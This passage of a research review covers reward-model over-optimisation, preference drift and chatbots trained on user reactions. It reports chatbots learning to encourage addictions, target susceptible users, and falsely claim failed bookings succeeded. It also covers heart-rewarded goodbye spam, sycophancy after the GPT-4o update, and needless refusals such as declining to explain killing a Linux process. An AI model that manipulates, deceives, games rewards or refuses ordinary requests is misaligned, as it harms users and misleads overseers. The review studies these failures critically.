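In PRISM-X, further training made the chatbots more sycophantic, more inclined to seek a relationship with the user and more long-winded. Critics worry that training a chatbot to please one person will make it flatter that person, but the chatbot trained on everyone's ratings changed in the same way, so removing the personal codes would not solve the problem. People reward these traits in a short trial, and Kirk and colleagues warn that they may do harm over a longer period. The trial lasted less than an hour on average, too short to show whether people would tire of the flattery.

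A related objection is that personalisation confirms what people already believe. A user who thinks goldfish have a three-second memory may prefer poems that repeat the myth, and a reward fitted to that user's choices would encourage more of them. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* accepts that a common standard may be reasonable for things like factuality and safety. A developer could therefore personalise tone and length but keep one reward for accuracy, much as DeepMind gave Sparrow separate reward models for preferences and rule-breaking. It is hard to decide what to personalise on contested political or religious questions.

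Personalising a reward model can also make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues measured declines of up to 20% on tests of these abilities, which they call the "personalization tax". A separate reward for safety might limit the decline in safety, but they did not test one.

Personalised rewards affect privacy because they require a record of each user's preferences. Poddar and colleagues point out that their method needs only a few choices from each user and no demographic details, which reduces what a company has to collect. But the numbers the method inferred from those choices separated simulated users clearly by type, and they could separate real users by politics or religion in the same way. Participants in PRISM-X preferred methods that ask people what they want over methods that infer it from their background or chat history. Asking openly gives users more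 control over the record, although the company still holds it.

### When a higher reward makes a chatbot worse

Training a chatbot too hard on any reward can make its replies worse. Measuring this with people would require a huge number of judgments, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced them with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a chatbot for a proxy's score and scored its replies with the gold model.

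At first both scores rose. Then the gold score turned down while the proxy's kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- choosing the best of n replies: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the initial gain and β how quickly it fades. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of the peak. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. At zero, the gold model scores the chatbot no higher than before training. The team fitted the first formula to results with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

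Part of the problem is ordinary noise. Suppose a proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and the error follow bell curves of equal width. A reply that scores 2 points above average on the proxy can then be expected to score only 1 point above average on the gold model. Noise of this kind makes progress slower than it looks but never reverses it, so the downturn must have another cause. For example, the proxy may make larger errors on the unusual replies that hard training produces.

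Larger proxies and more labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance from the starting policy. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so it only had an effect like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

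Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, connect over-optimisation to faults that users noticed in early chatbots, including long-windedness, hedging and needless refusals. For example, Llama 2's chatbot refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Lambert and Calandra object to the common assumption that a chatbot is improving as long as its reward is rising.

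*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2024 with direct methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. A partial remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that the policy cannot exploit one model's mistakes as easily. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this kept performance close to its best through very long training, even after the researchers corrupted 25% of the labels, and it still helped when they corrupted 35%.

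### Whether noisy or contested labels bring the downturn forward

Gao and colleagues' gold model always preferred the reply it scored higher, so their experiment didn't include raters who were inconsistent or who disagreed with each other. Both are common in real data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from very small to nearly 50%, with more disagreement on ambiguous prompts. It argues that reward models memorise these errors and that policies then exploit them.

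*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that, up to a point, reversing labels at random barely changed how often reward models picked the better reply. The models' predictions became less confident, and on one dataset with 30% of labels reversed, this made the predicted probabilities more accurate.

This follows from the arithmetic of the Bradley–Terry model. If 90% of people prefer reply A and noise reverses 30% of the labels at random, A's share falls to 66%. A still wins, but its lead in score shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66. Each label also becomes less informative. For closely matched replies, 100,000 labels with this much noise carry about as much information as 16,000 clean ones. Since Gao and colleagues found more over-optimisation with less data, noisy labels should also worsen it, though extra labels could compensate.

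Errors concentrated on particular kinds of reply are more dangerous, because extra labels would repeat them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that training on the 20% of pairs with the weakest estimated preferences significantly harmed a reward model. Reversing labels that looked wrong improved the model, but, like the filtering in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, it risks treating sincere minority votes as errors.

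When raters disagree about what they want, there may be no single point at which further training starts to make people less satisfied. If 60% of people want rhyming poems and 40% want looser ones, training could please the majority for a long time while the minority grows less satisfied from the first step. Researchers cannot detect this with one gold model. They could extend the experiment by using a separate gold model for each group, training a proxy on the groups' mixed labels, and recording when each group's gold score starts to fall.

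## Formal models and simulations of changing preferences

Without dates on the votes, nobody can tell whether a dataset comes from two groups that disagree or from one group that changed its mind. Suppose raters compare the two goldfish poems over a year. In the first half, 70% prefer A, the neat rhymes, and in the second half only 30% do. With equal numbers of votes in each half, the pooled share is 50%, so the reward model gives both poems the same score. But today's raters prefer B by 70% to 30%, which corresponds to a gap r(A) − r(B) of ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85.

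A developer who knows when votes were cast can give old ones less weight. If old votes get a quarter of the weight of new ones, A's share becomes (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.3)/1.25 = 38%, and the gap becomes −0.49. This estimate is closer to current preferences but less precise, because the weighted votes carry as much information as about 74% of the same number of equally weighted ones. Discarding the first half of the votes gives the right share on average but leaves only 50% of the data. For this pair, discarding gives the smaller expected squared error once there are more than about 20 votes in total. But most real pairs get one vote, and old votes also give a reward model information about tastes that have not changed.

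The remaining error matters less when β is small. With β = 0.1, training on the weighted votes makes a policy that initially wrote each poem half the time write B more than 99% of the time, so getting the direction of the gap right matters far more than getting its size right.

### A reward with a date

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add this kind of weighting to DPO. They start from the dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which a reply's score can change over time:

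P(A over B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

The aim is to learn the scores at the present time, T. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation, minimises the sum over all votes of

−γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(r(chosen, T) − r(rejected, T))

Here t is the time of the vote, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old votes lose weight. As in ordinary DPO, β log(π/π_ref) replaces r. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

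In several experiments the researchers set γ to 0.95, which halves a vote's weight about every 13.5 time steps. If the year of goldfish votes spans 100 steps, the first half gets about 7% of the total weight. A's share is then 33%, close to the current 30%, but the effective sample size is only about 39% of the total.

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on the method's regret, which is how much current reward the trained policy loses compared with the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

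d · √B · n^(−1/4)

where d is the number of features that describe a reply, n is the number of votes and B caps the total drift. Halving this limit takes 16 times as many votes. When preferences are fixed, standard methods have a limit that halves with four times as many.

The proof assumes a simple policy that scores replies by a weighted sum of features. It also requires some votes from every time step, a starting policy that writes a wide enough range of replies, and a known value of B, because the right γ depends on B. Each step supplies a limited number of votes, so collecting more takes more time. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n and the limit rises instead of falling. The guarantee is therefore useful only when drift slows down or stops.

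The researchers created artificial preference drift over 100 time steps and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot. They measured how often the chatbot's implied scores favoured the reply preferred under the latest labels.

| Simulated change | Result compared with methods that ignore time |
| --- | --- |
| Poll answers move gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Above 60% accuracy, against about 55% |
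| Labels switch suddenly from one automatic scorer to another | Up to 20 points better |
| Labels move gradually from a helpfulness score to a safety score | More than 10 points better |
| No change | About the same |

The advantage was largest when the change came late and reversed nearly every label. Son and colleagues report little difference when the change reversed 70% of labels or fewer. Putting the date in the prompt, so that the chatbot could learn the change itself, hardly helped.

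These results show that discounting old labels works when most of them are wrong and the developer knows roughly when they became wrong. In the tests with helpfulness and safety scores, the researchers chose γ using the date of the switch, which a developer would rarely know. None of the experiments included people whose preferences changed, and nobody rated the finished chatbots' replies.

A single discount also treats all raters alike, so if only some of them change, it throws away good labels from the rest. *PEARL* (2026) studies this partial drift. In one simulation, 75% of users gradually reversed their preferences over three rounds of training and then settled. Every method's average reward fell sharply during the change. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists continuous adaptation as a direction for future research and warns that a model may forget earlier abilities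 as it adapts.

### Drift in real votes

Real preferences may not reverse as sharply as simulated ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured drift on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models. Visitors can pick a winner, call a tie or say both replies are bad. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change.

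Visitors became harder to satisfy without clearly changing which model they preferred. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But when visitors did pick a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

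The MILABOT team suspected that its bot's scores shifted because its users changed. A changing population can't fully explain the rise on Chatbot Arena, which was 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared voters with their own earlier votes. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived.

Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts barely changed the result. But the data contain no prompt text, so requests may have become harder in ways the controls missed. The researchers identified voters by network address, which several people can share. The steady share for stronger models is an average, so particular pairs could have reversed.

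This kind of drift would affect a reward model trained on thumbs-down reactions or scores out of 7, because the same reply would get worse labels later. A model trained only on choices between replies would be fairly safe. One remedy is to discount old labels, and Chen and colleagues tested another that keeps them. For each of 18 models, they used votes on other unchanged models to estimate the monthly shift, then subtracted it. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could do the same by including a fixed set of old replies in every new batch to be rated.

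People can also reverse individual choices, at least on hard moral questions. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who had completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with six comparisons repeated twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when it involved more trade-offs.

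Some of this was probably random wavering. But the researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models differed more as the time between sessions grew, which suggests that some people's reasoning had changed. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection but not those that come from fatigue or inattention.

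### When the chatbot causes the change

A discount on old votes follows users wherever their preferences go, even if the chatbot led them there. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a formal model of this problem. It has five parts:

- the situation s, such as the conversation so far
- the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions
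- the actions a that the chatbot can take
- a rule that gives the probabilities of the next situation and the next cognitive state
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state

The same person can score the same reply differently in different states, so identifying the best policy requires first deciding which of those scores count.

In one of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. To compare what the assistant would recommend under different objectives, suppose Alice asks it what to have for dinner on ten evenings. It can suggest a healthy meal, or it can tell her to stop worrying and order a burger.

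Alice starts worried about her health. While worried, she scores the healthy suggestion 1 and the reassurance −2. Reassurance makes her relaxed by the next evening, and she then scores the healthy suggestion 0 and further reassurance 3. The healthy suggestion keeps her worried or makes her worried again. If we treat the healthy suggestion as the chatbot's neutral default, the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare give these results.

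| Objective | Whose scores count | What the chatbot does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Alice's on each evening | Reassures her (25 points against 10) |
| Final | Alice's at the end, applied to all ten evenings | Reassures her (30 against 10) |
| Initial | Alice's at the start, applied to all ten evenings | Suggests healthy meals (10 against −20) |
| Natural shifts | Those Alice would have had under the default | Suggests healthy meals (10 against −20) |
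| Constrained real-time | Alice's on each evening, but her preferences must develop as they would under the default | Suggests healthy meals |
| Myopic | Alice's on the current evening only | Suggests healthy meals (1 against −2) |
| Privileged | Those of whichever Alice the developer considers right | Depends on the developer |
| Unambiguous desirability | Neither Alice may do worse than under the default | Suggests healthy meals |

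Under the real-time objective, the chatbot loses 2 points on the first evening and gains 3 on each of the other nine, so influencing Alice is worthwhile from the third evening. Under the final objective, it is worthwhile immediately, because the relaxed Alice approves even of the reply that changed her mind.

Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF similar to the final objective because raters judge a reply after reading it. A reply that wins the rater over with flattery or false authority is therefore rewarded for it. They also list RLHF under the myopic objective, which fits training that ends after one reply.

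The objectives that protect Alice here can still reward harmful influence in other cases. If the developer had learned her preferences when she was relaxed, the initial objective would reward keeping her that way. If a doctor's warning then made her worry again, the chatbot would reassure her until the worry went away. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining might not help, because a relaxed Alice would ask for more reassurance.

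The initial objective can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to satisfy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life. A chatbot that helps him become one would make him miserable, and so would one that follows the natural-shifts objective, because he would have kept the ambition if left alone. A myopic system can also cause harm if influencing people raises its reward immediately, as clickbait does. A longer planning horizon would let the system account for the trust a website loses by using clickbait, but it would also make slower kinds of manipulation worthwhile.

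Forbidding influence can also harm the user. Suppose Alice is recovering from an eating disorder and needs reassurance. Every number in the example can stay the same, but now the chatbot should reassure her. The initial, constrained and unambiguous-desirability objectives all prevent this, because the worried Alice objects or because her views would change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone can't always show which changes are legitimate.

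Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The model also assumes that the developer knows how Alice's preferences respond to each reply and what counts as having no influence. But even a healthy menu may affect what she wants. Adding scores from two versions of Alice requires a common scale, which was also a problem for comparing groups under the max-min approach.

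Alice may not have changed her mind when she asks for a burger. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish immediate wants from goals, long-term commitments and values, which can all conflict at the same moment. They propose that developers regulate how a chatbot influences the way people's preferences develop, so that changes are coherent, free of manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. Developers would still need a way to tell whether a person endorses a change on reflection or has been successfully persuaded to accept it.

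### Training on feedback from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users reward harmful replies. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot that already had safety training and had it talk to simulated users in four settings: therapy-style conversations, travel and event bookings, advice about risky decisions, and political questions.

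1. The chatbot held conversations of one or two turns with users who had different backgrounds and problems.
2. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The researchers trained the chatbot on these examples with a method that, unlike DPO, does not need pairs of replies. They then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

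Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the chatbot encouraged users' addictions and other destructive habits. In the booking setting, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, since users couldn't see the error message. The researchers found similar problems when they trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

They then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that those users rated harmful encouragement highly. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour mainly with them and to give the others appropriate advice.

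The background notes had described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to recognise. The researchers removed this clue in follow-up tests with equal numbers of both types. A difference in favourite colour was enough for the chatbot to learn whom to target. When both types began with identical messages, the chatbot had to work out the user's type during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. About one in five harmful conversations was therefore with someone who would not reward the harmful behaviour.

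Selective harm is hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Reading a random sample of 100 conversations might also miss the problem. Even if every conversation with a susceptible user were harmful, the sample would include no harmful ones about 13% of the time.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding safety examples did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of making them.

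The experiment is strong evidence that this kind of training can teach a chatbot to single out people who reward bad advice. It doesn't show how many real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users give such feedback, the booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky action always had a good experience. They reply that a small susceptible minority is enough, which their 2% result supports. But real feedback may be sparser and less consistent, which could make it harder to learn from such a small minority.

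The study also provides little evidence about lasting changes in preferences. The researchers describe the chatbot's behaviour as gaming users' feedback, because it mostly exploited weaknesses that the users already had. They tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, where gradual influence might lead to better feedback, but the training was too unstable to make the chatbot more harmful. Since no simulated user returned for a second conversation, only longer trials with real people could show whether the chatbot's influence persists.

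## Assistants trained on user reactions and trials of how users change

A company whose chatbot is already in use can learn from real users instead of simulated ones. Real users leave hearts, thumbs-downs and requests for a different answer, and a reward model can learn to predict any of these. The labels are free and come from the people the chatbot is meant to serve. The developer still has to decide which reactions count as approval, as Jaques and colleagues did on a small scale with laughter and sentiment.

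### Rewarding replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on its users' behaviour to select the chatbots' replies. A 6-billion-parameter chatbot, fine-tuned on novels, wrote four candidate replies to each message. The reward model, which was much smaller, scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring reply.

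The team tried three definitions of approval:

- the user sent at least one or two more messages after the reply
- the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply
- the user gave the reply a high rating, from one to four stars

Star ratings carried little information because 84% were the maximum. A selector trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2% (±2.5). The other two signals did better. In a 30-day test on new users, the team compared three selectors with the same chatbot sending unselected replies.

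| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The selector that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back. Someone may keep typing because they enjoy talking to the chatbot or because it hasn't yet given them what they want, as the MILABOT team had also suspected. Length also depends on more than the quality of replies. For example, adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

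These gains are relative, so a 30% improvement could mean that 13% of users stayed instead of 10%, or 1.3% instead of 1%. The write-up is also unfinished, with an "X" in place of some figures. Its abstract gives a gain in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest in the results is 54%, part of which came from switching to a better chatbot. The averages leave out conversations of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones would have made them unstable. They are therefore little use for studying the heaviest users, for whom dependence would be the greatest worry. The company did not measure whether users were better off for staying.

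### Rewarding hearts

Meta used reactions to train the chatbot itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that paid raters who follow a company's guidelines do not represent everyday users, and that rewards should come from users directly. As the signal, they chose the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to Meta AI's replies. About one reply in 1,000 receives a heart.

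The team preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted who would stay. New users who gave hearts to a share of replies 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that earning more hearts would make people stay, since people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to react and to return.

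Meta trained the reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, and counted the rest as negative examples. MILABOT's team, by contrast, had left out users who gave no score. Most missing hearts probably have nothing to do with the reply, because many people never use the heart at all. Even so, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version received in live tests.

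Users rarely see two replies to the same message, so the team could not use the Bradley–Terry loss. Instead, it trained the reward model to score each reply separately by predicting the probability that it would get a heart. When the team split up Anthropic's helpfulness pairs to imitate this kind of data, accuracy fell by only about 3%.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot. All three had a KL penalty and the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on paid annotators' judgments, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The company randomly assigned users to a version and collected at least a million messages for each.

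| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Average score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 28% in the version with the larger weight. The effect was clear but small, at 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% gain at the smaller weight is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats messages as independent, though one person may send many.

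The goodbyes are a case of over-optimisation. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to have received a heart. The version with the most weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, and in one conversation it answered a user's gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

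Chai's rule would have penalised these replies, since a farewell tends to end the conversation. Both companies tried to learn what users like from their behaviour, but Chai's reward favoured replies that kept people talking, while the other company's favoured signing off.

Otherwise, the main change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones and gave low scores to some justified refusals. Han and colleagues therefore relied on the other two rewards to protect accuracy and safety, but the table shows that these rewards only partly succeeded.

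### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update that used a similar reward. The update was to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. It added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, along with more recent data and changes to memory. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that ChatGPT had become much more sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

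OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an update had led its chatbot to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update had done well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company launched the update on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' unease.

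The live trial was a weak safeguard against this fault. OpenAI's live trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, among other things, and the update had been trained on the same reactions, so a chatbot that had only learned to attract approval would also have passed.

OpenAI's two accounts explain the failure somewhat differently. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the rollback, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account, dated 2 May, more cautiously suggests that several changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Willison (2025), a programmer who had criticised the first account as thin, welcomed the second as much more thorough.

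A small example shows how an extra reward could have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. The candid reply leads by 0.4 overall if the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.3, but trails by 0.2 if the weight is 0.6. With β = 0.1 and a policy that starts out equally likely to write either reply, this increase in weight lowers the chance of the candid reply from 98% to 12%.

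OpenAI has not published the real weights or the test results, so outsiders cannot check how much the thumbs reward contributed. According to the first account, ChatGPT was already learning from thumbs, so it is unclear how the April signal differed from the earlier one. OpenAI could measure the new reward's contribution by training the same update without it and comparing the two versions. Meta's trial made this comparison for hearts, which makes it better evidence about cause, although it measured cheerfulness rather than sycophancy.

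OpenAI promised to block future launches over faults in behaviour even when live trials look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions and much more to users' long-term satisfaction, let volunteers try some updates early, and let users choose among several personalities. Project Lily's rule against flattery fits these promises. But a reviewer's low mark changes the chatbot only if it outweighs the reward the same reply earns from users.

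### Why approval favours agreement

Paid raters reward agreement too. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and found that, other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

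*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which people chose between styles directly. The 500 American participants discussed a personal situation with three versions of GPT-4o, one that affirmed their views, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. The versions were unlabelled and appeared in random order. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

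Users can like an assistant's agreement even when it does harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments on this with 1,604 people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

The researchers first measured how often 11 language models affirmed what a user had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, selecting only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Reddit's verdicts reflect one community's norms, but the researchers got similar results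 with other human judges.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set either to validate what they had done or to disapprove of it. On seven-point scales, people who got validation judged themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than people who got disapproval. They also rated the replies about 9% higher and were about 13% more willing to return for similar advice. A reward based on either of these last two measures would favour the validating chatbot.

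The experiment compared validation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. It therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from validation and how much from disapproval. The researchers also did not establish who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some people may have been right to feel more justified. The other two experiments are stronger on this point because they used imagined disputes in which the Reddit forum had judged the person to be wrong, and validation had even larger effects there. In one of them, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the advice less when they were told it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much.

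### Liking, wanting and benefit over a month

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied whether people tire of a chatbot that flatters or befriends them, which a single conversation can't show. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they recruited a sample of 2,028 British adults matched to the census. Each person talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

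The researchers used a steering vector to control how much the chatbot acted as if it were forming a relationship with the user. The vector is a pattern they could add to or subtract from the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding it made the chatbot warm and personal, so that it talked about its own feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five vector strengths from −1 to +1, and to either emotional or political topics.

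After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed throughout. Raters who compare the two styles in one sitting judge them as users do on the first day, so a reward model trained on such comparisons would overestimate how much users still prefer warmth a month later. It would still rank the two styles correctly, at least within four weeks. If the gap had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have closed after about 11 more conversations.

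Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. Their sadness rose by about 2 points a week overall, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, which may partly explain it. After the month, people who had used the warm versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship than those who had used the cold ones. Among another 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the researchers found no such difference a month later.

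The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a 95% interval of ±0.05 standard deviations. This rules out all but a tiny benefit or harm from warmth over a month, but it doesn't show whether either kind of chatbot is better than none. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

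Kirk and colleagues also classified individual participants and found that in 23% of them, sadness at parting rose while liking fell, which they treat as a sign of dependence. That figure means little by itself, because a quarter of participants would have fit this pattern if both measures had moved up or down at random. The comparison between groups is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used a warm version than among those who used a cold one, or about one extra case for every 23 people.

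Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth strength of about +0.5, and people liked the most effusive version less. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, fairly close to the peak.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial of how a chatbot's agreement, rather than its warmth, affects people. They assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, people with the affirming chatbot felt better after conversations and found them more helpful. But by the end they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent as much time with others as before and were no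 more open to being wrong.

The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned that measure as exploratory, so another trial should confirm the result before anyone relies on it. Agreement also kept its appeal in this trial, where people felt slightly more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the sense of connection and understanding declined. People may tire of warmth sooner than of agreement, although the two trials also differed in their questions and topics.

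### Preferences that shift with use

Using a chatbot can also change whom people want to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. People rated the AI above the human only if they had said they preferred the AI, although a language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic regardless of that preference.

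Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again. Judging by their group sizes, however, about 68% of the AI group had preferred an AI at the start, so that group barely changed, while the share in the other group fell from 62% to 46%. Most of the gap therefore came from people who talked to a stranger and afterwards found humans more appealing than they had expected.

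Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Participants' preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is closer to Carroll and colleagues' worry that chatbots could cause preference drift.

### Choices in the moment and judgments later

These trials are a reason to discount a thumbs-up, but not to ignore it. Someone who has just had an argument may want comfort and know that it isn't advice, and comfort has value even if it changes nothing. Not everyone chooses flattery, either. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, 45% of participants preferred the neutral or challenging chatbot. A company that overrules its users' reactions replaces their taste with that of its own reviewers, which was Han and colleagues' objection to relying on paid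 raters.

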